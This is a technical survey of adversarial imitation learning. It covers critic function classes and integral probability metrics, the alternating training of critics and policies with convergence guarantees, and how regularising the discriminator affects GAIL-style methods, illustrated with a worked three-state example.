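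If the distance is zero, every critic has the same average under P and Q. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so every function in the span also has equal averages. Because the span is dense in the bounded continuous functions, they have equal averages too. Those averages determine a distribution, so P and Q are equal. When the input space is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary Euclidean space), density is also necessary for zero distance to imply that P and Q are equal.

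The example has four state-action pairs, so the span is dense only if it contains every function on them, which requires dimension four. The flag for s0 and the constants span only two dimensions. Adding a critic for (s0, a1) and a corresponding one for s1 supplies the other two, so any two different distributions over the four pairs have different expectations under at least one critic.

A class of critics made up of single neurons σ(w·x + b) meets this condition if the activation function σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Their weighted sums are networks with one hidden layer of any width, which can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. With ReLU neurons, the weights can be restricted to a ball of radius 1, because a neuron with large weights is a multiple of one with small weights, and the span contains all multiples.

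Zhang and colleagues write that the density result fails for sigmoid and tanh neurons when the weights are bounded, which seems too strong. Differences between sigmoids with nearby small weights, divided by a power of the spacing between the weights, approach polynomials in x, and polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on a compact set. The main drawback of bounding the weights is that these sums need very large coefficients.

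Omitting the bias term causes a worse problem. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh proved that if the inputs lie on a sphere and the neurons have no bias, some different distributions are at distance zero. For example, every ReLU neuron without bias has the same average under the densities on a circle proportional to 1 + sin 3α and 1 − sin 3α, where α is the angle. A two-layer critic without bias would have this problem if its inputs were normalised to unit length.

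Training never brings the distance exactly to zero, so it matters more what a small distance implies than what a zero distance does. Zhang and colleagues showed that if a function g is a weighted sum of critics plus a constant, its averages under P and Q differ by at most the distance times the smallest sum of absolute weights that can produce g. In imitation learning, the g of most interest is the true reward. A larger critic class can produce g with smaller weights, which explains why bigger critics help even though single-neuron critics already have a dense span.

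For functions outside the span, the guarantee can be very weak. Zhang and colleagues compared the single-neuron ReLU distance with the bounded Lipschitz distance, the IPM over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most the ReLU distance raised to the power 2/(d+3), where d is the input dimension. With 17 input dimensions the power is 1/10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a ReLU distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most about 0.63, out of a maximum of 2.

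### Critics matched to the generator

The bad distribution in Corollary 3.2 puts all its mass on a finite set of points, which many generators could never do. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, used this to argue that critics need only distinguish well between distributions that the generators in use can produce. They say that F has restricted approximability for a set G of distributions if, for all P and Q in G, the IPM over F lies between two increasing functions of the Wasserstein-1 distance, both zero at zero. Within G, a small IPM therefore implies a small Wasserstein distance, even if F cannot distinguish other distributions.

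For d-dimensional Gaussians with bounded means and well-behaved covariances, a single ReLU neuron is enough as the critic. The resulting IPM is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance and, when all the variances are equal, at least a constant times 1/√d of that distance. For exponential families (distributions whose log-density is a weighted sum of fixed statistics, minus a normalising constant), weighted sums of those statistics work as critics.

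The most interesting case is a generator that is an invertible neural network. Bai and colleagues start from the identity

KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = E_P[log P − log Q] − E_Q[log P − log Q]

The right-hand side is the difference in averages for one critic, log P − log Q. Because the generator is invertible, a network with at most two more layers can compute this critic. The IPM over such networks is therefore at least the sum of the two KL divergences, which is at least a constant times the squared Wasserstein-1 distance. If a generator in this class drops many modes, the IPM will be detectably above zero.

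The generators must be restricted in some way. Bai and colleagues noted that arbitrary networks could probably implement pseudorandom functions, and Chen and colleagues later developed this concern into the theorem about generators that fool all polynomial-size critics.

Bai and colleagues also trained GANs on points from a circle and a spiral, which their theorems do not cover, using ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They measured the IPM with a freshly trained critic, and it tracked the Wasserstein distance closely during training. They conjectured that mode collapse on real data comes from poor optimisation rather than from weak critics. These experiments only weakly support the conjecture, because small networks can approximate Lipschitz functions well in two dimensions and the difficulties described above appear in high dimensions.

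In imitation learning, G is the set of occupancy measures that the available policies can produce. In the three-state example, a learner that takes a2 with probability q is at total variation q from the expert. The single critic that equals 1 in s1 gives a distance of 0.9q, so it is nearly as good as the full class of critics. It gives a distance of zero between the expert and a distribution with 0.9 on s1 and 0.1 on s2, but no policy can produce that distribution because every run spends 0.1 of its discounted time in s0.

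However, Bai and colleagues' construction for invertible networks is hard to copy in imitation learning because it needs a formula for log P − log Q. For two policies, one part of this difference depends on their action probabilities and another on how often they visit each state. The second part depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer cannot write down a critic class that is sure to contain the difference.

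### Detecting differences and estimating the distance

A very large class can detect differences that a small one misses, but training has access only to samples, and a large class also picks up the accidental differences between them. Bai and colleagues give the example of a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each. Two batches drawn from it, each with a number of samples polynomial in d, are at least a constant apart in Wasserstein distance with high probability, although the true distance is zero. A critic from such a large class would penalise a learner that imitated the expert perfectly.

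Zhang and colleagues describe the choice of F as a trade-off between discrimination and generalization. F must be large enough to separate different distributions but small enough that the distance computed on samples is close to its true value. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reward classes in imitation learning. A small class can give a small R-distance between quite different policies, but their generalization theorem requires the class to be limited. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the classical metrics, which require more than a finite sample can provide, and treats the restricted distance as the more useful notion of closeness.

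The trade-off can be less severe than the size of the network suggests. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) evaluates a GAN by an IPM over a benchmark class, such as functions with a given degree of smoothness, and treats the network critics as approximations to that class. One term in the error bound is the error from approximating the benchmark functions with networks. Another is the sampling error in the real data, which the benchmark class can limit even when the network class is large. A large critic is therefore less of a problem when the benchmark functions are smooth.

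## How the critic and the policy are trained against each other

A neural network distance has no formula, so training has to search for the best critic, and the best critic changes whenever the policy does. The usual algorithm therefore trains both together. For the difference in a critic's average between the expert and a learner with policy π, write

L(π,f) = E_ρE[f] − E_ρπ[f]

where ρE and ρπ are the two occupancy measures. The training problem is then

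min over π, max over f in F, of L(π,f)

If F contains the negative of each of its critics, the inner maximum is the IPM. The problem can be described as a game in which one player picks f to make L large and the other picks π to make it small. As in GAN training, the usual algorithm alternates small updates to f and π.

### One round of training

```
start with a policy π and a critic f
repeat K times:
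    run π in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits
    draw a batch of pairs from the expert's recordings
    L = (average of f on the expert's pairs) − (average of f on the learner's pairs)
    change f to raise L, keeping f inside the critic class
    take f(s,a) as the reward for each pair the learner visited
    change π by reinforcement learning to raise its return under that reward
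return the last policy, or a mixture of all K policies
```

The expert and policy averages of f both weight a state-action pair from time step t by γᵗ, to match the occupancy measure. Rescaling the critic's network parameters after each update can keep f inside its class, and a gradient penalty is a softer substitute.

The critic can serve as the reward because the expert's average does not depend on π. For a fixed critic, lowering L means raising the learner's average of f, which is 1−γ times its return under the reward f, so the policy step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Chirra and colleagues treat converting the critic's output into a reward as a separate design step, because a classifier's output can be converted in several ways. With an IPM, the output needs no conversion. Adding a constant to the critic leaves L unchanged, but in a task where runs can end early, a positive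 constant rewards the learner for prolonging the run and a negative one rewards it for stopping.

Ho and Ermon's GAIL follows the same loop with a classifier trained on a logarithmic loss. It updates the policy with a trust-region step, which limits how far the policy can move in one round.

Suppose the learner in the three-state example chooses a1 with probability 0.8, and the critic has one adjustable value for each of the four state-action pairs, all starting at 0. The slope of L with respect to each value is the expert's occupancy of that pair minus the learner's. A gradient step of size 1 therefore sets the critic to 0.02 at (s0, a1), −0.02 at (s0, a2), 0.18 at s1 and −0.18 at s2. These values reward the learner for reaching s1 and penalise it for reaching s2, although the calculation did not use the true reward.

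Under this reward, choosing a1 in s0 is worth 0.02 + 9 × 0.18 = 1.64, because the discounted weights of all later steps add up to 9. Choosing a2 is worth −1.64. A common policy update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's value and η is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This maximises the average value minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the old policy. With η = 0.5, the odds of a1 against a2 rise from 4 to 4 × e^1.64, or about 20.6, so the learner now takes a1 with probability 0.954. Its return rises from 7.2 to 8.58.

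Almost all of the 1.64 comes from the critic's value at s1, a later consequence of the action. Behavioural cloning has no such term because it compares only actions. In the second round, the difference in occupancy at s1 falls from 0.18 to 0.042, and one more step each for the critic and the policy brings the probability of a1 to 0.994.

A real program has to estimate the learner's occupancies from runs. There is about an 11% chance that none of ten runs of the original learner would visit s2, in which case there would be no difference for the critic to use in that round.

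### Why the learner needs fresh data

The same expert recordings can be reused in every round, but the learner's average of f changes with its policy, so each round needs new runs. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) identify this as the drawback of matching averages of the reward. The method can't be used where the learner is unable to practice, and it is expensive on a physical robot.

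Reusing old runs gives the critic a wrong comparison. If the second round of the example reused the first round's runs, the estimated difference at s1 would still be 0.18, more than four times its current value, and the critic would keep correcting a difference that was mostly gone.

### Mixtures of policies and the no-regret argument

For a fixed critic, L is linear in the learner's occupancy measure, because the critic's average under the learner is a weighted sum of the occupancies. The IPM is a maximum of such linear functions, so it is convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two occupancy measures is at most the same weighted average of its values at each. The occupancy measures form a convex set, because they are defined by linear equations and the requirement that no occupancy be negative.

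The distance need not be convex in the policy's own probabilities. Suppose that a learner reaches a goal only by taking the right action twice in a row, with probability x each time, and that its distance from the expert is 1 − x². The distance is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 it is 0.75, which is above 0.5, the average of those two values. Representing the policy with a neural network adds further curvature.

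A mixture policy draws one policy at the start of each run and follows it throughout, so its occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of the policies it draws from. This allows a short proof, based on regret, that alternating training works. Regret is the difference between a player's average result over K rounds and that of the best single choice in hindsight. A method is no-regret if its regret tends to zero as K grows, whatever the other player does.

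Let the critics be f₁, …, f_K and the policies π₁, …, π_K, and let the critic's and the policy's regrets be at most ε₁ and ε₂. Because L is linear in the occupancy measure, the distance between the expert and the equal mixture of all K policies is

max over f of the average of L(πₖ, f)

≤ the average of L(πₖ, fₖ) + ε₁

≤ the average of L(π_E, fₖ) + ε₁ + ε₂

= ε₁ + ε₂

The first inequality uses the critic's regret. The second uses the policy's regret, since the expert's policy π_E is one of the fixed policies it is measured against. The last line holds because L(π_E, f) is zero for every critic f. So if both players have vanishing regret, the mixture's distance from the expert also vanishes, apart from a sampling error when the expert's averages are estimated from recordings.

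The guarantee covers the mixture, but the individual policies may never converge. Suppose the expert takes a1 only 80% of the time, the critic takes gradient steps as before, and in each round the learner switches to the best policy for the current critic. The critic's four values are then always 0.1c, −0.1c, 0.9c and −0.9c for some number c. If c is positive, the learner always takes a1, which lowers c by 0.2. If c is negative, it always takes a2, which raises c by 0.8. Starting from 0.7, c goes to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, then back to 0.7, so the learner repeatedly takes a1 for four rounds and a2 for one. Over each cycle, the mixture takes a1 80% of the time, as the expert does, but the latest policy is always at total variation 0.2 or 0.8 from the expert.

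Swamy and colleagues note this rapid shifting and recommend adding an entropy bonus, which favours policies that keep some randomness. The learner's best policy then changes smoothly with c, and if the critic's steps are small enough, c settles at the value where the learner takes a1 with probability 0.8. Their theorem gives a near-optimal policy in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the accuracy and the length of the task, and only logarithmic in the numbers of states and actions. It assumes a finite state space, a convex critic class and a solver that finds the best reply in each round.

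Most of the computation can be hidden in that solver. In an example from the same paper, each of |A| actions at each of T steps leads to a new state, and the expert always takes the last action. The learner then has |A|^T possible paths to choose from, or about a million with two actions and 20 steps.

The early algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) describe the critic as giving the best reply in Abbeel and Ng's method, and the policy as giving it in Syed and Schapire's. With d features and accuracy ε, Abbeel and Ng's method needs on the order of (d/ε²) log(d/ε) rounds, and Syed and Schapire's needs on the order of log(d)/ε².

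Shani and colleagues replaced the complete solution with a single small step for each player. Both players use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent with a penalty for moving far from the previous point, and the policy's step is the exponential update in the example. The learner also receives a bonus for trying state-action pairs it has rarely visited, because the critic's reward for a state is useless if the policy never gets there. For finite state and action spaces, they proved a bound on the total shortfall against the expert over K rounds, under the worst reward in the class. The bound is a term of order √K plus a term proportional to K, which is smaller with more expert recordings. The bound on the average shortfall therefore falls towards a floor set by the second term, and the part above the floor shrinks as 1/√K. A neural network version, which the proof does not cover, performed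 about as well as GAIL on simulated control tasks.

### What gradient training reaches

With neural networks, the policy's optimization problem is not convex, and the critic's generally isn't either. The first question is therefore whether the alternating updates converge at all.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the R-distance in 2020, analyzed this training for a kernel critic, a weighted sum θ·g of fixed features g with a bound on the size of θ. They subtracted a quadratic penalty on θ from the critic's objective and added a bonus, such as entropy, to the policy's objective. Each iteration takes one gradient step for the critic and one for the policy, using small random batches of data. They measured progress by adding the squared size of the policy's gradient to the squared distance that a further step would move the critic. If each batch has on the order of 1/ε samples, this sum falls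 below ε at some point within on the order of 1/ε iterations, for a total of order 1/ε² samples. The proof assumes that the gradient estimates are unbiased, that the policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, and that every policy's state distribution converges quickly to a long-run average.

A policy can be poor even where the gradients are small. Suppose the learner in the three-state example sets the probability x of a1 by passing one parameter through a sigmoid. The gradient of x with respect to that parameter is x(1−x). At x = 0.001 the squared gradient is about one in a million, so the policy appears to have nearly converged, but its total variation distance from an expert that always takes a1 is 0.999.

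Chen and colleagues tested the loop on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), MountainCar (rocking an underpowered car out of a valley) and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot). For each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded 500 of its runs. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The neural critic had hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For the kernel critic, they froze both hidden layers at their random starting weights and trained only the output layer, so comparing the two critics isolates the effect of learning the features.

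Over five runs per setting, the neural critic led to slightly higher reward than the kernel critic, but its training tended to be unstable and took longer to converge. Taking ten critic steps per round instead of one made little difference for the kernel critic. The results are weak evidence of how much the critics differ in reward, because they are curves for three fairly small tasks, each with the step sizes that gave the highest reward. They also do not test the theorem closely, because the policy steps used proximal policy optimisation, which limits large updates, instead of the plain gradient steps in the proof.

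Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, showed when the training loop finds the best policy rather than just a point with small gradients. Their main condition is that the objective be strongly concave in the critic's parameters, which means that for each policy it has a single peak and at least a fixed amount of downward curvature. In each round, the critic's parameters are updated until they are close to this peak, and then the policy takes one step.

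The error after T rounds falls as 1/√T for four standard policy updates and as 1/T for a regularised trust-region update. The total number of samples needed for accuracy ε ranges from order 1/ε² for the regularised trust-region update to order 1/ε⁴ for several of the others. Guan and colleagues mention two earlier, narrower global results, one by Cai and colleagues for linear systems with quadratic costs, and one by Yufeng Zhang and colleagues for very wide networks in a linear type of environment.

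A penalty on the critic's parameters makes a linear or kernel critic strongly concave. In a deep network, the penalty would have to outweigh the network's curvature, and a penalty that strong also changes the objective. Guan and colleagues bound the remaining return gap, over all rewards in the class, by ε plus the largest value the penalty can take. A small penalty keeps this bound tight but makes the curvature weak, which slows convergence.

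### Reusing old runs

Collecting fresh runs for each critic step takes a lot of interaction with the environment, so practitioners often train the critic on stored runs from the learner's earlier policies. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, studied how old this data can be. They compared the expert with an equal mixture of the N most recent policies. Over K training iterations, each policy update changes the action probabilities by an amount of order 1/√K, so N updates change them by at most order N/√K. If N grows more slowly than √K, this change vanishes as K grows, and the method still converges without correcting for the age of the data.

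A larger N increases the error from outdated data but reduces the sampling noise, because the critic averages over more pairs. The best N is of order (|S|/(H|A|B))^(1/3), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of a run, and B is the number of new runs per round. Reuse therefore helps most when there are many states.

In empty grid rooms of 3×3, 5×5 and 9×9 squares, the version with N = 32 matched the expert after about 1,000 steps in the environment. The version without reuse needed 10,000 steps in the smallest room and had still not matched the expert by then in the other two. With five actions and runs of 27 steps in the 9×9 room, the formula gives less than 1 even for B = 1, so the theory fits the direction of the effect much better than its size. Reuse also helped at every N tested on three simulated robots with neural networks, a case the proof does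 not cover, though the best N followed no clear pattern.

### Faster rates and better starting points

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reduce interaction with the environment by learning a model of its transitions. A no-regret method updates the critic using the losses from all earlier rounds, and the policy is the best one under the most favourable transition model that fits the data. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of runs needed for a return gap of ε scales with the variance of the return divided by ε², so nearly deterministic tasks need fewer runs.

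Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtained a faster rate by adding two penalties to the objective. One penalizes the critic's squared values, averaged over the expert's and the learner's visits, and the other penalizes the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. Both penalties add curvature, which offsets part of the sampling error. With K learner runs and N expert runs, the error is of order 1/K + 1/N, even when the expert's policy is stochastic.

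This error is the duality gap of the modified game, which measures how much the players could still gain by switching to their best replies. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not bound the plain return gap at the same rate. The bound on K contains the inverse of each charge's strength, and reducing the bias in the original objective to about ε would require shrinking the strengths roughly in proportion to ε, so the required K would return to order 1/ε². For alternating updates of a language model and a reward, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives a duality gap of order 1/√K, provided the rewards are bounded.

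All these bounds describe long training, but practitioners also care about the first few rounds. Experiments have repeatedly found that starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning helps little, because the policy deteriorates as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to the critic. Their bound contains a term equal to 1/K times the difference between the return gap under the true reward and the return gap under the initial critic. Cloning does not control this difference if the critic starts at random. In the three-state example, a random critic is as likely to favour s2 as s1, and one that favours s2 pushes a good clone towards a2.

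Their remedy is to start the critic at log π(a|s), where π is the cloned policy. If the expert maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus, the logarithm of its action probabilities equals the true reward plus a term that cancels when comparing the returns of two policies. For a clone that takes a1 with probability 0.8, the initial reward is −0.22 for a1, −1.61 for a2, and 0 in s1 and s2. Under this reward, the expert's return is −0.22 and the clone's is −0.50, so the first policy step moves towards a1.

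The improved bound includes a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's chance of being in a state to the expert's. In the example, C is infinite because the clone reaches s2 and the expert never does. An expert trained with an entropy bonus has some chance of visiting every reachable state, but C can still be very large, and it is largest when the clone strays furthest from the expert. The theory covers only finite state spaces.

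Xu, Chen and colleagues tested pretraining with neural networks on eight simulated control tasks. When they pretrained only the policy, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining, and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the critic as well made learning faster and steadier, most clearly on standing and walking on two legs. Each curve averages only three runs.

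## Limiting the critic and what experiments show

Each update has to keep the critic inside its class. An IPM needs some limit on the critic to stay finite, but the limit is optional for a classifier trained on a logarithmic loss, as in GAIL, because its objective is finite anyway. Nearly all the experiments below use such classifiers, so they are good evidence about how a limit affects training but weaker evidence about IPM critics.

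### Hard bounds

Weight clipping, the method of the first Wasserstein GANs, resets any weight outside the range −c to c to the nearer end after every update. The class is then every network of the chosen shape with weights in that range. This puts an upper bound on the networks' slopes, but the bound is loose. With c = 0.01, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a spectral norm of at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, which it reaches only if every weight is −c or c and the signs align. With random signs the norm is about 0.2, and three such layers in a row shrink any difference between inputs to less than a hundredth of its size. The reward can therefore be almost flat. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, say that clipping can also make the critic itself hard to optimise.

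Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, estimated with power iteration. The resulting networks are 1-Lipschitz, like those Chen and colleagues analyse. The Lipschitz bound holds at every input, including inputs that no policy visits. These networks cannot represent many 1-Lipschitz functions, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most.

### Penalties and other preferences

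A gradient penalty adds a cost to the critic's loss:

λ · E[ (‖∇f(z)‖ − k)² ], with z = u·x + (1−u)·y

Here x is an expert pair, y is a learner pair and u is a random number between 0 and 1, so z lies on the straight line between x and y. The gradient is with respect to the state and action, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is usually 1. The penalty discourages steep critics, but a critic can still be steep where the gain in L outweighs the penalty, or in regions that the lines do not cross. A penalised critic therefore may not compute the Wasserstein-1 distance.

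Blondé and colleagues tried a one-sided penalty, which applies only to slopes above k, and it worked about as well. They also tried evaluating the gradient at noisy copies of the expert's pairs, or of the learner's, instead of on the lines between them. Using the lines gave higher and steadier returns on all but the easiest task. They suggest that using the lines makes the reward rise gradually from the learner's behaviour to the expert's.

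With a classifier, the penalty can apply to the logit (the network's output before the sigmoid) or to D, the probability that a pair comes from the expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the logit, while Blondé and colleagues apply it to D. The slope of D is D(1−D) times the slope of the logit, so at D = 0.99 a logit slope of 10 gives D a slope of only about 0.1. A penalty on D therefore does little to limit the logit's slope where the classifier is confident.

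Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. This favours small weights but sets no maximum, since a strong enough gradient can keep a weight large. An information bottleneck passes the state-action pair through a noisy code and penalizes the information that the code carries. This hides fine details of the input but does not bound the critic's slope. Xu and colleagues noted in 2020 that the bottleneck improves GAIL in practice but that no rigorous theory explains why.

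### How a limit changes the reward

For the robot arm that stops a millimetre from the expert's point, an optimal critic with values between 0 and 1 can give the same reward everywhere except at that point. An optimal 1-Lipschitz critic can be minus the distance to the point, so the reward rises as the arm moves closer.

The limit also sets the scale of the reward. In the three-state example with all distances equal to 1, the best 1-Lipschitz critic is 1 at (s0, a1) and s1 and 0 elsewhere, so the advantage of a1 over a2 is 1 + 9 = 10. If the distance between s1 and s2 is 0.1 instead, the advantage is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The exponential policy update with η = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a1 by about 148 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. To keep such differences from destabilising training, Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein version of GAIL subtracts the mean from each batch of rewards and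 divides by the range. The drawback is that the rewards still span the same range when the learner nearly matches the expert and most of the remaining variation is noise.

Even when a classifier's slope is limited, the reward computed from it can be steep. Ho and Ermon's reward is −log(1−D) when D is the probability of "expert". If the slope of D is at most k, the slope of this reward is at most k/(1−D), which is 2k at D = 0.5 and 100k at D = 0.99. The alternative log D has a slope of up to k/D, so it can be very steep where D is near 0, which is where an untrained learner starts. Blondé and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer −log(1−D).

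That reward can spike when the discriminator is overconfident, rising from 0.69 at D = 0.5 to 6.9 at D = 0.999. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes how scores near 1 for poor behaviour cause such spikes and destabilise the policy. One remedy, called CREDO, clips outlying rewards. Orsini and colleagues had found that clipping improved results only slightly with this reward, and greatly only with a reward that grows exponentially with the logit.

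### Experiments up to 2021

Xu and colleagues tested gradient penalties of different strengths on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained GAIL with three expert runs of 1,000 steps, 3 million environment steps, γ = 0.999 and three random seeds. Penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave better learning curves than 0 and 10. Reducing the number of layers, which they also recommend on theoretical grounds, made no clear difference.

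They attribute the benefit to better generalisation from a simpler critic class. But the curves measure return, not the gap between the distance on samples and its true value, so they would look the same if the penalty helped by smoothing the reward. The null result for depth gives some support to the smoothing explanation, but three seeds on three tasks are too few to settle the question.

The gradient penalty matters more when training reuses stored runs. In *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, Blondé and Kalousis (2019) reused runs to cut the interaction with the environment that GAIL needs by up to several orders of magnitude, and added a gradient penalty for stability. Blondé and colleagues then tested training without the penalty, using ten demonstrations, every 20th step of each, and five seeds with 16 parallel workers each. Without the penalty, the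 learner's return was almost zero. Spectral normalisation helped slightly and adding random noise to the expert labels helped considerably, but with either one the learner stayed far below the expert. With the penalty, it came close to the expert's return.

When each update used only fresh runs, GAIL reached its best performance without the penalty. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah but sped it up on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Blondé and colleagues explain the contrast with methods that reuse runs by how the policy's value estimates are trained. Those methods usually fit each estimate partly to the next one, so a narrow peak in the reward becomes a peak in the values, and the policy then moves toward it.

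A smooth reward limits this effect if small differences between state-action pairs do not grow too quickly. Suppose the reward's slope is at most δ, and a small change in the state-action pair grows by a factor of at most c per step. The reward k steps later then changes at a rate of at most δcᵏ, so the slope of the value is at most δ(1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ/(1−γc), provided γc is below 1. Blondé and colleagues publish a smaller bound, δ/√(1−γ²C), where C corresponds to c². Their proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which is not valid in general. If the state never changes and γ = 0.9, the value's slope can be 10δ, while their formula gives a limit of about 2.3δ. Their broader conclusion that a smooth reward can limit the value's slope still holds, but it gives little assurance in tasks where small differences grow quickly, such as a robot losing its balance.

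Orsini and colleagues tested whether a penalty is needed on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five in locomotion and five with a simulated robot hand, varying more than 50 settings at random. They scored each option by the 95th percentile of its results, roughly what the best of 13 random tries would achieve. Spectral normalisation worked best overall, with gradient penalties, dropout (randomly switching off units) and weight decay only slightly behind. The best penalty strength was 1, and the best weight decay was far stronger than is usual in supervised learning. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), agents performed excellently without an explicit limit. Limits helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, especially with human demonstrations.

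These results contradict the claim that the gradient penalty is necessary. The learning rate partly explains them. Discriminators without an internal limit did best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and learning this slowly also limits the discriminator. Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother. Orsini and colleagues chose settings by the true return, which a designer without a reward function cannot compute. The four best methods were much less sensitive to the learning rate, so they are safer for someone who cannot tune it.

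### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The ranking does not carry over to other kinds of task. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined existing formulas, and the search kept those whose policies ended closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. After 200 candidates, the winner was

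r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the logit, an estimate of the log of the expert's occupancy divided by the learner's. They then tested GAIL's formula and the new one under five limits on three MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. They took the limits' settings from Orsini and colleagues. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the expert.

| Limit on the discriminator | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
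|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus on its output | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

For GAIL's reward, the best option was no limit at all, and spectral normalisation, which had performed best in 2021, was by far the worst. The result for no limit agrees with what Blondé and colleagues saw when the policy learns from fresh runs, as it did here. Spectral normalisation may have failed because the inputs are grids of zeros and ones. Moving one object by one cell changes two entries, a distance of about 1.4, so a 1-Lipschitz logit can change by at most that much, however much the move matters. The games are also few, and the search was run on one of them, SpaceInvaders.

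The discovered formula itself limits the reward to values between 0 and 1. It also gives almost no reward for very poor behaviour. Chirra and colleagues associate logits near −2 with random play. At −2, GAIL's reward is 0.127, or 18% of its value when expert and learner are equally likely, while the discovered reward is 0.002, less than 1% of its value when they are equally likely. They argue that this near-zero reward gives the policy a less noisy signal.

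A smooth critic can be wrong for tasks with sharp boundaries, such as the point where a collision happens or a wheel leaves the road, because it blurs them. *DecompGAIL* (2025) tested gradient penalties with a strength of 1 on two road-traffic simulators. The penalties modestly improved a standard multi-agent version of GAIL but lowered the overall realism of the stronger method.

In their 2026 work on pretraining the critic, Xu and colleagues varied the weight of the regularisation term in the reward's training objective. Performance was strong at weights from 0.1 to 1 and worse at 2, where the term began to dominate the objective. This resembles the 2020 pattern, although the term may not be the same kind of penalty.

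### Signs that the critic is too strong or too weak

A critic that is too strong separates the expert's pairs from the learner's perfectly. If D is close to 0 at every pair the learner visits, the reward −log(1−D) is also close to 0 at all of them, which gives the policy almost no signal to improve on. With log D, the rewards are large, negative and sensitive to tiny changes in D. Keeping some expert pairs out of training helps detect memorisation. If the critic scores these pairs like the learner's, it has memorised the expert pairs it was trained on.

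If the critic is too weak, the measured distance is near zero while the policy's return stays poor. A critic can be weak because its function class is small, like the flag for s0 in the three-state example, or because it has had too little training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per policy update leaves a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. The paper's remedies are several discriminator updates per round, stored examples from earlier rounds and clipped rewards. Training a new critic against a frozen policy, as Bai and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two causes of weakness, because if the new critic gives a larger distance, the old one was undertrained.

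A learner can perform poorly even when the discriminator's accuracy is near 50%. Given equal numbers of expert and learner pairs, the best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + ½ × total variation. In the three-state example that is 60%, yet the learner loses a fifth of the return. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the tabletop game Klask, shows the same pattern with a real network. GAIL's discriminator settled at 55–60% accuracy with a loss of about 0.68, against 0.693 for guessing, and the play was poor. The discriminator had learned something relevant, since its logit fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball, but the logits covered a narrow range and the policy did not use the signal.

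### Reward sign in tasks that can end early

The sign of the reward can also make comparisons between critics misleading. A reward that is always positive, such as −log(1−D), favours long runs, while one that is always negative, such as log D, favours short runs.

In a variant of the example, a2 ends the run instead of leading to s2. The learner still takes a2 with probability 0.2, and after rescaling its visits to sum to 1, the best classifier gives D ≈ 0.51 at (s0, a1) and s1. With log D as the reward, always taking a1 gives a return of 10 × (−0.68) = −6.8. Taking a2 gives a single reward of log D, so the learner does better by taking a2, which the expert never takes, unless D at (s0, a2) is below about 0.001. A limited critic may well not go that low.

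The positive reward fails in the opposite case, where the expert takes a2 to finish the task. Suppose D is 0.5 for finishing and 0.1 at every state-action pair of a run that continues. Finishing earns 0.69 and continuing earns 10 × 0.105 = 1.05, so the reward favors continuing. An IPM critic can wrongly favor either finishing or continuing, because limits on its slope do not fix the constant added to it.

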